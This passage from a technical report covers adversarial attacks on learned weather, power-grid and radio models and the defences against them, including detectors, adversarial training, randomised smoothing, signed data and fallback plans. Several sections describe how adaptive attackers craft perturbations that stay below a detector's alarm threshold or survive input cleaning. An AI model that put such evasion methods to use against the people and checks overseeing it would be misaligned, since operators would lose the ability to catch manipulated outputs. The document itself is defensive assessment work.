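where m is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state, e is the measurement error, and the matrix H gives what each meter would read for any state. Software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best and checks the residual m − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain. A broken meter usually leaves a large residual.

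Liu, Ning and Reiter, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe attacks that get past this check. The attacker adds an error a to the readings, chosen so that

a = Hc

for some false change of state c. The altered readings are then H(x + c) + e, exactly what the meters would have shown if the state had really been x + c. The estimate moves by c and the residual stays the same.

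For example, suppose two meters measure the power flowing along one line, in megawatts. H is then a column of two ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings. The size of the residual is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A course project at the University of Toronto describes this as the measure used by the checks that such attacks bypass.

| Readings | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residual |
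|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100 | 102 | 101 | −1 and +1 | 1.4 |
| One meter altered by 10 | 110 | 102 | 106 | +4 and −4 | 5.7 |
| Both meters altered by 10 | 110 | 112 | 111 | −1 and +1 | 1.4 |

A threshold of 3 would catch the change to one meter but miss the change to both. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the residual in the last row is identical to the one in the first. In the radio and weather cases, a larger perturbation is easier to find, but here the attacker could alter both readings by 50 megawatts and the residual would still be 1.4. An operator might notice that the flow was implausible, though.

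The attack requires an accurate H and write access to every meter that the false state would affect, so the check can still catch an attacker with outdated plans or partial access. If a third meter on the line still read 101 while the other two showed 110 and 112, the residual would grow to 8.3. A switch that had opened since the attacker copied the network plan would change H and could also expose the attack.

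This example involves no machine learning, but a learned model that used the estimated state as its input would receive false data that had already passed the grid's main consistency check. The same applies to weather. If someone altered temperature, wind and pressure together to match another possible state of the atmosphere, a physical consistency check would find no imbalance. The short-range forecast would still predict the original weather, so it acts as an extra meter and limits how far an attacker can shift the analysis in one cycle without producing large departures.

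### Attackers who design around the detector

Many proposed detectors are neural networks trained to separate clean inputs from altered ones. They often do well against the attacks used to train them. But an adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector, can search for a perturbation that both misleads the main model and keeps the detector's score below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors for image classifiers and defeated all of them.

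Tramèr (2022) gives a theoretical reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a detector were reliable up to a perturbation size of ε, so that every harmful change within that distance of a clean input set off the alarm. An operator could then build a model that resisted all perturbations up to half that size:

1. Take the received input, which may be altered by up to ε/2.
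2. Search within ε/2 of it for any input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean original lies within that distance (assuming that the detector accepts clean inputs).
3. Give the main model's answer for the accepted input. It lies within ε of the clean original, so the detector's guarantee means that the answer is right.

This procedure shows that a claim of reliable detection is almost as ambitious as a claim to have built a robust model. It isn't a practical defence, because the search in step 2 could take an impossibly long time. The argument also applies to forecasts if "right" means "close to the forecast from clean data". Imgrund and colleagues note that nobody has yet built a weather model with certified robustness. A supplier who claims to detect every harmful perturbation of a weather model should therefore have to provide unusually strong evidence.

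Anand and Pappas measured what an adaptive attacker could do to their forecasts of one customer's electricity consumption. The attacker knew the forecaster, the detector and its threshold, and increased the perturbation until the next step would have triggered the detector. They tested two detectors. One used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input, and flagged inputs that the network reconstructed badly. The other flagged large differences between the received data and earlier predictions. Before each test, they trained the forecaster further on attacked data to make it more robust.

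| Detector | False alarms | Average error, clean data | Average error, unflagged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 4 to 5 a month | 46 | 225 |
| Prediction error | 2 to 3 a year | 46 | 108 |

The data were in kilowatts. Both detectors limited the attack, but it still more than doubled the error in one case and nearly quintupled it in the other, without triggering an alarm in either case.

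In this test, the detector based on prediction error allowed less than half as much damage as the autoencoder and raised far fewer false alarms. Anand and Pappas prefer the autoencoder because each unit of perturbation caused less error with it (0.35 units, against 0.46). An operator might well disagree, because the attacker chooses the size of the perturbation and the autoencoder let through one nearly three times as large.

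Testing a detector against only one attack can make it look more effective than it is. On another dataset, daily births in the United States, a gradient-based attack against the prediction-error detector raised the average error only from 379.1 to 379.5. A second attack raised it to 922. That attack needed no access to the forecaster, but it used the alarm threshold and the correct future values, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

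### When detection works

Even a strict monitor can rule out crude attack methods. In the GenCast test, an attacker would have needed the newest and most efficient method to have a good chance of avoiding detection.

Longer attacks are easier to detect. If an attacker has to alter eight analyses in a row to hide a storm for two days, pooling them gives the monitor 40 million values instead of 5 million. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of detecting a 0.08% rise in the total standard deviation would increase from 58% to over 99.99%. This still assumes that the errors are independent and their variance is known exactly. An operator would gain more from measuring how the natural variance changes with the weather than from collecting more values.

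In radio, the fixed perturbations that make the most realistic attacks are also the easiest for a monitor to detect. After the receiver subtracts the decoded signal, random noise averages out over many blocks, but a repeated waveform does not. In the earlier two-message example at a PNR of −10 decibels, the perturbation moved each block by 1.18 standard deviations of the noise. If the operator knew the waveform and its phase stayed steady, combining 16 blocks would increase the shift to 1.18 × √16, or 4.7 standard deviations. The monitor would then detect the perturbation 99% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though an energy detector might never find it. Uncertainty about the noise power hardly affects this method because it relies on the waveform's pattern rather than on extra power. A moving receiver or drifting clocks would break the alignment between blocks, but they would also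 weaken the attack.

A defender may be able to predict the attack's pattern. Weather centres have the parameters of their own models, so they could compute the perturbation that would most effectively produce a false forecast of a gale over London, then check how strongly the day's errors resemble it. This could be far more sensitive than measuring total variance. If the GenCast perturbation was 4% of the normal noise in each of 5 million independent values, it shifted the errors by 0.04 × √5,000,000, or about 89, standard deviations along its own direction.

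The defender would not know the target, so they might test 3,000 patterns, one for each of three kinds of extreme weather in 1,000 cities. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, each test would need a threshold of about 4.5 standard deviations. The defender would then detect the perturbation about 99% of the time if a predicted pattern had a correlation of only 0.08 with it. If the perturbation was only 0.08% of the normal noise, its length would be 1.8 standard deviations, and this search would almost always miss it.

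Imgrund and colleagues did not try such a test, and it might work less well than these figures indicate. Natural errors in the analysis also tend to line up with patterns that grow quickly, so clean data could resemble the predicted perturbation. The centre would have to measure how often that happens in its own archive. An adaptive attacker could also avoid the most obvious patterns, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. This is still the most promising kind of monitor to test, because it checks for the alignment that lets a small perturbation have a large effect.

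### False alarms when attacks are rare

Four analyses a day make 1,460 a year, so a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 15 false alarms a year. Suppose an attack happens once in ten years and alters eight analyses, and the monitor has a 58% chance of detecting each one. Over the decade, staff would receive about 146 false alarms and about five real ones. About 3% of the alarms would be real, and staff might have stopped taking them seriously by the time of the attack.

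Because the five real alarms would come close together, the monitor could alert staff only when it had flagged at least three of the eight analyses in a two-day block. False alerts would then fall to about one a century, and the monitor would still catch 94% of such attacks. This calculation assumes that clean analyses set off alarms independently, but each analysis inherits errors from the one before, so false alarms would also come in clusters. A centre would need to replay several years of its own data to find the true rate of false alerts.

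The number of false alarms grows with the number of tests. A centre that tested each of 100 satellites four times a day would run 146,000 tests a year and receive 1,460 false alarms at a 1% rate. To keep the total to about one a year, each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0007%. The GenCast results seem to be based on a similarly strict rate, which could make sense for a large set of monitors but not for a single one. A radio receiver that checked 10,000 blocks a second at a 1% rate would raise 100 false alarms every second, so it has to combine evidence from many blocks before alerting anyone.

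An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate during storms. Imgrund and colleagues point out that extreme weather is anomalous by definition, so a monitor that looks for unusual data may flag a real storm. Suppose storms affect 2% of analyses, and the monitor wrongly flags 30% of those and 0.4% of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate is only about 1%, even though it casts doubt on 30% of the analyses that matter most. A centre therefore needs to measure the false-alarm rate for storms separately, using past events for which it has good reason to trust the data.

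## Choosing protections for the model and its data

Any monitor with a tolerable number of false alarms will miss some attacks, so a service also needs protections that work when no alarm sounds. Some make the model less sensitive or its data harder to falsify. Others limit the harm when a forecast is wrong.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error on past data. Adversarial training reduces the error under attack. It looks for the parameters θ that

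minimise the average over the training data of max error(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε,

where y is the correct answer and the maximum covers every perturbation δ within the budget. In practice, the program attacks the current model, trains it on the altered inputs paired with the correct answers, and attacks again, because the updated model has different weak points.

Anand and Pappas tried this on state-space forecasters, which carry a running summary of past values from one time step to the next. As in their detector tests, only the alarm threshold limited the attacker. The table shows average errors before and after the extra training. The last column is the error under attack minus the error on clean data.

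| Dataset | Clean data | Under attack | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 → 0.013 | 0.069 → 0.065 | 0.057 → 0.053 |
| River flow | 10.62 → 7.35 | 12.06 → 10.10 | 1.44 → 2.75 |
| US births | 379.1 → 366.1 | 380.3 → 367.2 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

The training reduced the error under attack by 5%, 16% and 3%. For river flow, the whole improvement came from better forecasts on clean data, and the attack added almost twice as much error as before. For traffic, the training made clean forecasts about 6% worse. A supplier that quotes only the error under attack could present a model as more robust when it is only more accurate, so a buyer should ask for the error on clean data as well.

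Defences based on retraining are often tied to the attacks used in training, according to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). Anand and Pappas trained forecasters against a gradient-based attack. Their other attack, which needs no access to the forecaster, caused nearly four times as much error on the traffic data. They report results for it only on forecasters without this training, so the results don't show whether the training would have helped against it.

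Their analysis also suggests an easier precaution: checking the model's parameters to see whether its internal memory amplifies old values instead of letting them fade. In a simplified version of the forecaster, such amplification can make an attack's effect grow exponentially with the length of the input history or the forecast.

### What robust training would cost for a weather model

No one seems to have trained a global weather model adversarially or certified one as robust. Imgrund and colleagues expected adversarial training to be either prohibitively expensive or harmful to accuracy, and left it for meteorologists to explore. Arif and colleagues didn't test a defence either, though they name formal verification as future work.

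Based on the GenCast attack, an adversarial training step would need roughly 400 times as much computing as an ordinary one. An ordinary step uses one round of denoising, while computing one perturbation took 50 search steps of eight rounds each. Even if the extra training lasted for only 1% as many steps as the original training, it would need about four times as much computing.

Developers could save most of this by limiting the search to one round of five steps. But the single-round attack achieved only about a third of the full attack's effect on rain, so the model would be trained against a weak attack. For now, Imgrund and colleagues recommend that developers test robustness as systematically as accuracy. Choosing the more robust of two models takes little effort and may force an attacker to use a perturbation large enough for a monitor to detect.

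### Randomised smoothing and its guaranteed radius

Randomised smoothing runs the model many times on copies of the input with random noise added, and averages the answers:

g(x) = average of f(x + e),

where f is the original model and e is bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ in every input. A small perturbation moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the average can't change much. The method needs no retraining, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) points out.

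The overlap also makes a guarantee possible. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, prove that no perturbation with a total size below

R = σ√(ln(1 + ε²/C))

can shift the smoothed output by ε or more. Here C is the variance of the original model's answers when the noise is added, and ε is the largest shift that the operator will tolerate.

Suppose a model predicts electricity demand from the temperatures of eight cities. Noise of 1 °C in each temperature makes its answers scatter by 50 MW, and the operator can tolerate a shift of 100 MW. Then

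R = 1 × √(ln(1 + 100²/50²)) = √(ln 5) = 1.27 °C.

The guarantee holds if an attacker changes one city's temperature by up to 1.27 °C, or all eight cities' temperatures by up to 0.45 °C each. The attacks on Swiss demand forecasts changed temperatures by up to 2.2 °C. A change of that size in all eight cities has a Euclidean norm of 6.2 °C, far outside the guaranteed radius of 1.27 °C.

Zhang and Frank get a larger radius by also measuring G, the length of the smoothed model's gradient. The shift is then at most

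√(C − σ²G²) × √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²) + R × G.

If G is 49 MW per °C in the example, the radius rises from 1.27 to 1.52 °C. The formula relies on the model now behaving almost like a weighted sum, which limits hidden sensitivity. Operators have to estimate C and G from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Zhang and Frank tested their method on estimating the rotation of handwritten digits, a much smaller problem than weather forecasting.

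The large number of inputs to a weather model is a serious obstacle to protecting it with added noise. GenCast's two input states hold about 10 million values. If a perturbation is 0.08% of the background error in each value, its total size is 0.0008 × √10,000,000, or about 2.5 background errors. To cover that perturbation, a centre would have to add noise and accept a possible shift in the forecast, which the table gives in multiples of the scatter that the noise causes.

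| Noise added to each input | Possible shift in the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 × background error | 24.5 × the scatter |
| 2 × background error | 2.0 × the scatter |

The first guarantee is almost useless, because a scatter of 1 °C would allow a false shift of 24.5 °C. The second looks better, but it requires starting data with five times the usual error variance, and the scatter would grow. If the GenCast perturbation was 4% of the background error, the added noise would have to be about 100 times the background error, which would erase the weather patterns.

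Smoothing also takes time, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies as its main weakness. A weather centre that already runs 51 forecasts could add independent noise to each and average them with little extra computation. But averaging weakens extremes; if ten forecasts each put 100 mm of rain on a different town, their average is 10 mm in each town. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports several studies that found an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

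The guarantee compares the attacked forecast only with the smoothed forecast from clean data, which may itself be wrong.

### A certified signal classifier

Smoothing is easier to apply to a radio classifier, which has far fewer inputs. Kim and colleagues chose it over adversarial training because no one can predict which attack a receiver will face. They first trained their modulation classifier on signals with extra noise. A little noise improved accuracy at every perturbation strength they tested, probably because the classifier had more parameters than training signals and benefited from the additional examples. Too much noise lowered accuracy, and adding more noisy copies lengthened training.

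In operation, the classifier labels 20 noisy copies of each received signal and takes a vote. In one test on an attacked signal, 14 copies got the correct label and six got the wrong one. If both labels were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 11.5% of the time, so the classifier abstained. In another test, all 20 copies got the correct label, and the classifier accepted it with 95% confidence. It would also have accepted a vote of 15 to 5.

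Passing the vote says little about how large a perturbation the classifier can withstand. That depends on the radius

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

a formula given in *Position* (2025), a critical paper on such guarantees. Here p₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often the winning label appears, p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Twenty unanimous votes show with 95% confidence only that p₁ is at least 86%, which gives a radius of 1.08σ.

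The smoothing noise has a total size of about √256 × σ = 16σ, because each signal consists of 256 real numbers. The guarantee therefore covers perturbations with up to (1.08/16)², or about 0.5%, of the smoothing noise's energy. If the smoothing noise is as strong as the receiver's own noise, the limit is a perturbation-to-noise ratio of −23 decibels. Ten thousand unanimous votes would raise it to −13 decibels, still below the −10 decibels in the earlier two-message example. The defence may work against stronger perturbations, as it did in some of Kim's tests, but this is not guaranteed.

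Letting a model abstain from a prediction helps only if the service has a fallback. A spectrum monitor can wait for the next signal, but waiting may make a control message arrive too late.

### Cleaning the input

Input cleaning tries to remove a perturbation before the data reach the model. One version, feature squeezing, simplifies the input, for example by rounding or blurring it. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) explains that feature squeezing can also detect attacks by flagging inputs for which the model's answer changes after simplification.

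Averaging neighbouring grid points would remove much of a perturbation like FABLE's, which lies mostly in fine detail, but it would also remove fine detail from real storms. If the pressure along a line of grid points is 1000, 1000, 970, 1000 and 1000 hectopascals, averaging each point with its two neighbours raises the centre of the storm to 990 and removes two-thirds of its depth.

The same problem occurs in audio. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification* warns that cleaning a recording to improve speech recognition can remove the evidence that the voice is fake. It proposes varying the strength of the cleaning for each input.

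A more elaborate method adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to restore a plausible input. Researchers have proposed this for classifying power grid events under real-time constraints, according to *INTARG* (2026). On a weather map, such a method might replace a record-breaking storm with a more ordinary one. It might also miss some attacks, because a method that looks for unrealistic patterns could let through changes like those that Ueyama and colleagues found by guided denoising.

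An adaptive attacker can include the cleaning step in the search for a perturbation and put the perturbation into the coarse patterns that survive cleaning. A cleaning method isn't worth buying if its supplier has tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it.

### Signed and encrypted data

A digital signature lets a forecasting centre check that data came from the stated sender and that nobody changed them on the way. The sender's computer combines the data with a secret key to produce a short code, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If someone changes even one digit of a temperature afterwards, the check fails. Each message also needs a timestamp or serial number, because otherwise an attacker could resend an old reading with its valid signature.

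Signing observations adds little to the computing load. A common type of signature takes up 64 bytes, so signing 60 million observations one by one would add about 3.8 gigabytes to each analysis, but one signature can cover a file of many thousands of observations. Most of the expense comes from replacing old instruments, protecting the keys and agreeing on a system with dozens of other countries. Signing works best as close to the sensor as possible, because a ground station that signs data on arrival will also sign any changes made on the satellite or in transmission.

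A valid signature proves where data came from, but not that the data is accurate. If somebody heated the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport, a signed feed would have delivered the false temperature with a valid signature. A satellite operator can also sign readings it has falsified, so signatures do not protect against the attacker who most worries Imgrund and colleagues.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading data in transit, which has some value because an attacker must estimate the atmosphere's state before computing the perturbation. However, weather services share most observations, and an attacker can make the estimate from public forecasts.

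The forecast needs protection as well. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* describes an attacker who alters the model's output before a cyclone-tracking program reads it. Robust training and checks on observations would not prevent this, because the attacker leaves the model's input alone. The centre can sign the forecast as soon as the model finishes, and the tracking program can refuse files without a valid signature. A learned model runs in minutes, so staff can also rerun it from its archived input with the same random numbers and compare the two outputs.

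### Limiting the influence of one source

Data assimilation normally treats the random errors of different readings as largely independent, which gives a satellite with many readings great influence. For example, one satellite might supply 100 readings of the same temperature, each with a random error of σ_o = 2 °C, when the background error is σ_b = 1 °C. If the satellite's operator falsifies all 100 readings by the same amount, the analysis shifts by 96% of that amount.

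A centre can reduce this share by assuming that all readings from one operator may also have a shared error, with standard deviation s. The share that reaches the analysis becomes

K = σ_b²/(σ_b² + s² + σ_o²/n),

where n is the number of readings. However large n gets, K can't exceed σ_b²/(σ_b² + s²).

| Assumed shared error | Share of the falsification that reaches the analysis | Typical analysis error if the satellite is honest |
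|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0.20 °C |
| 1 °C | 49% | 0.52 °C |
| 2 °C | 20% | 0.80 °C |

The last column shows the loss from distrusting an honest operator whose readings really are independent. The loss would be smaller where other satellites cover the same area.

This limit works best against large falsifications. To shift the analysis by 0.07 °C, an attacker must falsify the readings by about 0.07 °C without the limit and 0.35 °C with the strictest one, and both are well below a single reading's random error. The limit would still reduce the damage from an attacker who was already close to being caught.

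Taking the median of three operators' reports limits one dishonest operator's influence more firmly than averaging does. If two honest operators report 10.0 and 10.2 °C, the median lies between those figures whatever the third reports. The third can still move it within that 0.2 °C range, which may be enough for a computed perturbation to work. When all three operators are honest and equally accurate, the median's typical error is about 16% larger than the average's.

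### Withheld sensors and independent operators

A centre can keep some trusted sensors out of data assimilation and compare their readings with the finished analysis. False data can't pull these readings towards the analysis, although they can pull the next short-range forecast towards it. The centre should regularly change which sensors it withholds and keep the selection secret so that an attacker can't avoid them.

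The number of sensors needed depends on the size and pattern of the change. Suppose each sensor normally differs from the analysis by about 2 °C, independently of the others. The centre would then need about 210 readings to detect a 0.5 °C shift across a region 90% of the time with a 1% false-alarm rate, and about 10,600 to detect a shift of 0.07 °C. Averaging the readings would also miss the GenCast perturbation if its positive and negative changes cancelled out within the region. Withheld sensors therefore defend well against lasting regional errors but poorly against perturbations as small as those in the laboratory.

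These protections also reduce accuracy, particularly where observations are sparse. A centre can limit this effect by withholding a reading from one analysis and using it in a later reconstruction.

Comparisons are more useful when the satellites' operators are independent, but operators with different names may not be. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each of two operators. If those chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.01% chance of breaking into both. If the operators also share a software supplier, and there is a 0.5% chance of a break-in there that compromises both, the combined risk rises about 50-fold, to roughly 0.5%. An assessor should therefore ask who runs the ground stations and who writes the processing software.

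The strictest policy is to use only data from trusted sources. Imgrund and colleagues consider this necessary for safety-critical work such as military and space operations, but they accept that it may reduce accuracy and that an attacker could still compromise a trusted source unnoticed. By their count, a European centre that trusted only European and US operators would keep 63 of roughly 100 satellites. For most public services, it makes more sense to keep using data from the other sources and run a second analysis without it for comparison. This also has a drawback, because data assimilation needs a lot of computing and would have to run twice.

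### Comparing forecasts and the problem of concealed extremes

A centre could save computing time by running its physics-based model as a check only when the learned model predicts extreme weather. Imgrund and colleagues point out that this policy would catch an attack that invents a hurricane but miss the more dangerous attack that conceals a real one, because the concealed hurricane would not trigger the check.

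Running both models every time closes this gap unless the attack misleads both. Many weather services still run both, so they already pay for this protection and would lose it if they retired the physics-based model to save money.

The centre also needs a rule for when the models disagree, because Imgrund and colleagues note that learned models have predicted some extremes earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones. Suppose each model wrongly predicts a storm on 5% of calm days and misses 20% of real storms, and their errors are independent. The last two columns show what happens if an attack always succeeds against one model and doesn't affect the other.

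| Rule | False warnings on calm days | Storms missed | Attack invents a storm | Attack hides a storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on one model | 5% | 20% | Always a false warning | Always missed |
| Warn if either predicts a storm | 9.75% | 4% | Always a false warning | Missed 20% of the time |
| Warn if both predict a storm | 0.25% | 36% | False warning 5% of the time | Always missed |

No simple rule protects against both attacks. A weather service that considers a missed storm worse than an unnecessary evacuation could send a case to a forecaster whenever either model predicts an extreme. An electricity company could prepare for whichever forecast requires more reserve if the extra reserve costs less than a shortage.

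When the models disagree or staff distrust a data source, the centre could start the physics-based model from an analysis that leaves out that source, so that the models don't rely on one shared analysis.

### Several learned models

Learned models take little computing power to run, so a centre can easily compare several. This helps if a perturbation computed for one has less effect on the others. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) provides evidence from 732 starting states that researchers adjusted to make GraphCast more accurate, then gave to Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, the adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62% on average but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%.

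The comparison exaggerates the protection in one way, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two input times and leaves out some of its variables. It may also understate the protection, because some of the adjustments probably corrected real errors in the starting state. Such corrections would help any good model, but an attack would not contain them. When Ueyama and colleagues applied attacks made for GenCast to GraphCast, about half of the effect on rainfall remained.

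*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes a method that proposes changes to GraphCast's starting state and checks how each one affects a second model, Pangu-Weather, over a ten-day forecast. A change that improves both models' forecasts is more likely to be a real correction to the atmospheric state, while one that improves only GraphCast's is more likely to exploit that model's peculiarities.

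A weather centre could adapt this idea to check data from a suspicious satellite. It would prepare one analysis with the satellite's data and one without, then run both models from each analysis. If the data sharply changed one model's forecast and barely affected the other's, staff would have a reason to investigate. Nobody appears to have tested this against an attack. An attacker who knew both models could search for a perturbation that misled both, so models with different training data and designs are a better choice than two versions of the same model.

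### Human review and fallback

Forecasters are good at spotting absurd forecasts, but they might accept a false forecast as plausible as the one for Cyclone Amphan. Review works better if staff can check the forecast against something the attacker hasn't altered, such as a second model's map, satellite pictures from another operator or readings from withheld sensors. This review takes time and skilled people, and forecasts have to go out on schedule.

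A fallback mode specifies what staff use when they no longer trust the model. The simplest choice is an earlier forecast. Forecast errors roughly double each day, so starting from an analysis six hours older raises the error by about 19% (2^0.25 = 1.19), and starting from one a day older doubles it. To choose the latest forecast made before the suspicious data arrived, staff need to know when that data first came in. Switching from AIFS to ECMWF's physics-based model would not help if the analysis that both models start from was false.

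An electricity company could fall back on forecasts based on demand from similar past days. If this raised its typical forecast error from 1.5% to 4%, a grid with 9,000 MW of demand would face errors of about 360 MW instead of 135 MW. The grid would need more reserve while the fallback was in use.

An attacker who learns what triggers the fallback to the old system could set it off repeatedly and force the service to use worse forecasts. The service should therefore decide in advance who can order the switch and what evidence would justify switching back. It should also practise the switch on ordinary days to check whether the old system still works.

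### Falling back on conventional radio processing

A device with a learned receiver can keep a conventional one as a backup, though this takes extra chip space and energy. Errors can be detected much sooner in radio than in weather forecasting, because a checksum shows within milliseconds whether a block is correct. The device can occasionally decode the same samples with both receivers and switch automatically to the conventional one if it recovers many blocks that the learned one fails to decode.

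The performance lost by using the conventional receiver depends on how much better the learned receiver was, which the supplier has to measure on the intended equipment. The table shows the theoretical loss if the conventional receiver needs a stronger signal to do equally well, starting from a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. The range figures assume open space.

| Extra signal strength needed | Loss of maximum data rate | Loss of range at the same data rate |
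|---|---|---|
| 1 dB | 9% | 11% |
| 2 dB | 17% | 21% |
| 3 dB | 25% | 29% |

A phone user might not notice a loss of 9%, but a remote sensor at the edge of coverage could lose its connection. Switching also doesn't help if the perturbation pushes signals across decision boundaries that both receivers share, so the bench test of the two receivers should come first.

DeepJSCC is harder to replace because the transmitter and receiver were trained together to use a learned waveform. Both ends must switch to conventional compression and error correction, and they need a reliable way to coordinate the change. On a poor channel, the conventional system may also deliver no picture when DeepJSCC would have delivered a blurred one.

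A controller in an open radio access network could fall back on a fixed rule or the last settings known to work. These would respond less well to changing traffic, but a false measurement couldn't make them move phones back and forth between cells.

### Matching protections to attacks

| Protection | What it addresses | What it does not address |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Perturbations similar to those used in training | New kinds of attack |
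| Randomised smoothing | Any perturbation within the guaranteed radius | Larger perturbations, including those at realistic noise levels in global weather models |
| Input cleaning | Isolated errors and changes in fine detail | Changes that resemble normal data, and attackers who plan for the cleaning |
| Signatures and encryption | Forged data and tampering after signing | A heated sensor, a dishonest operator, a stolen key or radio interference |
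| Limits on one source | Large falsifications by one operator | Very small changes, or several operators acting together |
| Withheld sensors | Lasting errors across a region | Tiny changes, changes that average out, and areas with few sensors |
| Independent operators | One dishonest or hacked operator, if somebody compares the data | Shared suppliers and changes to the finished analysis |
| Physics-based check of forecast extremes only | Invented extremes | Concealed extremes |
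| Physics-based check of every forecast | Invented and concealed extremes that mislead only the learned model | False data that mislead both models |
| Several learned models | Perturbations that exploit one model's peculiarities | Perturbations that carry over to the others |
| Human review | Implausible forecasts and visible disagreements | Plausible false forecasts with nothing to compare them against |
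| Fallback mode | Attacks that staff have noticed, and missing data | Unnoticed attacks, and false data that also reach the fallback |
| Conventional radio processing | Perturbations that exploit the learned receiver | Jamming, and perturbations that work on both receivers |

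## Deciding whether a service may rely on the model

A service relies on a model if a wrong output could cause harm before anyone corrects it. A weather centre that issues automatic warnings from a learned model relies on it much more than one that shows its forecasters the model's forecast beside a physics-based one. Approval should therefore cover a particular use, since the same model may be good enough for forecasting tomorrow's temperatures but not for hurricane warnings.

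### The evidence to ask for

An operator or regulator should first ask which data the attacker can alter, for how many forecasts in a row, and whether the attacker knows the model's parameters and the monitor's threshold. They should also ask for the perturbation budget in physical units, given as both the standard deviation and the largest single change, alongside the normal noise. A percentage alone isn't enough, because the two interpretations of the GenCast budget differ by a factor of 28.

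The supplier should report worst-case results alongside average accuracy, because a model that does better on one can do worse on the other. In wind power tests by Heinrich and colleagues, the more accurate model was by far the easier to attack. The supplier should also run the same tests on the system that the learned model would replace.

The number of test days limits what a good result can prove. If an attack would work on a share p of all days, the chance that it fails on all n randomly chosen days is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A model that withstood the attack on all 100 test days could still fail on 3% of days, and a tester would need about 300 days without a failure to lower that limit to 1%. The limit applies only to the method used to search for attacks.

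Tests on gridded data need a manageable amount of computing. A search for an attack on GenCast took 50 steps of eight denoising rounds. Computing a gradient typically triples the work, so the search was equivalent to 1,200 rounds, the same number as an ordinary 15-day GenCast forecast (30 steps of 40). At that rate, 300 searches would need about as much computing as six runs of a 50-member ensemble. Including data assimilation in the search would require more.

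To judge the monitor, the operator needs the false-alarm rate and the share of attacks that succeed without an alarm, measured in the same runs. Combining separate measurements can mislead. Suppose an attack that ignores the monitor works on 80% of days and sets off the alarm on 95% of those. Only 4% of attacks then seem to succeed undetected. But an attacker who adapts to the monitor might accept success on 30% of days and avoid nearly every alarm, so almost 30% of attacks would succeed undetected.

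The last two items are a timed rehearsal of the fallback, including how accurate the fallback was, and a list of changes that would make the results out of date.

### An example file for gale warnings

Suppose a national weather service wants to use a learned model to issue gale warnings two days ahead. The service takes 300 past gales that the model forecasts correctly from unaltered data. For each one, it searches for changes to a single satellite's readings that would pass through data assimilation and remove the gale from the forecast. The figures below are invented.

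| Entry | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Operates one polar-orbiting satellite, knows the model and the monitor, and can alter eight analyses in a row | Tested as described |
| Perturbation budget | Standard deviation up to 10% of the instrument's noise | 10%, with a largest single change of 45% |
| Gales missed on clean data | No more than the physics-based model misses | 12%, against 15% |
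| Gales hidden without an alarm | At most 5% | 6% (27 hidden, 9 of them flagged) |
| False alarms | At most two a year | Two a year, both during storms |
| Fallback | Physics-based warning ready within an hour | 40 minutes in an unannounced drill |

The model fails one requirement, so the service should not issue warnings from it alone, but could use it alongside the physics-based model. The service reruns the 18 undetected attacks through the physics-based model and finds that two of them hide the gale there too. If a forecaster reviews every case in which either model predicts a gale, only those two attacks, or 0.7% of the 300 tests, would go unreviewed. With that many tests, the true share could plausibly be as high as 2.1%, which is still below the limit.

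The search targeted only the learned model, and an attacker who tried to mislead both that model and the physics-based one might do better. The service should also search for attacks on both models before it approves the combined system. Approval would lapse if the service retired the physics-based model.

The service would also retest after a new version of the learned model, an upgrade to the analysis, the addition of a new satellite with a large influence, or the publication of a stronger attack. An upgrade can matter a great deal even without an attacker, as ECMWF found with the first version of AIFS.

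### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Each system's instructions must state its accuracy, and backup or fail-safe plans may contribute to its robustness. Where appropriate, its technical safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model make a mistake.

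Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify an attacker, a perturbation budget or a pass mark, or require a worst-case test. A provider has to declare accuracy, but not accuracy under attack. The Act leaves the measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is meant to guide the people writing the standards and benchmarks.

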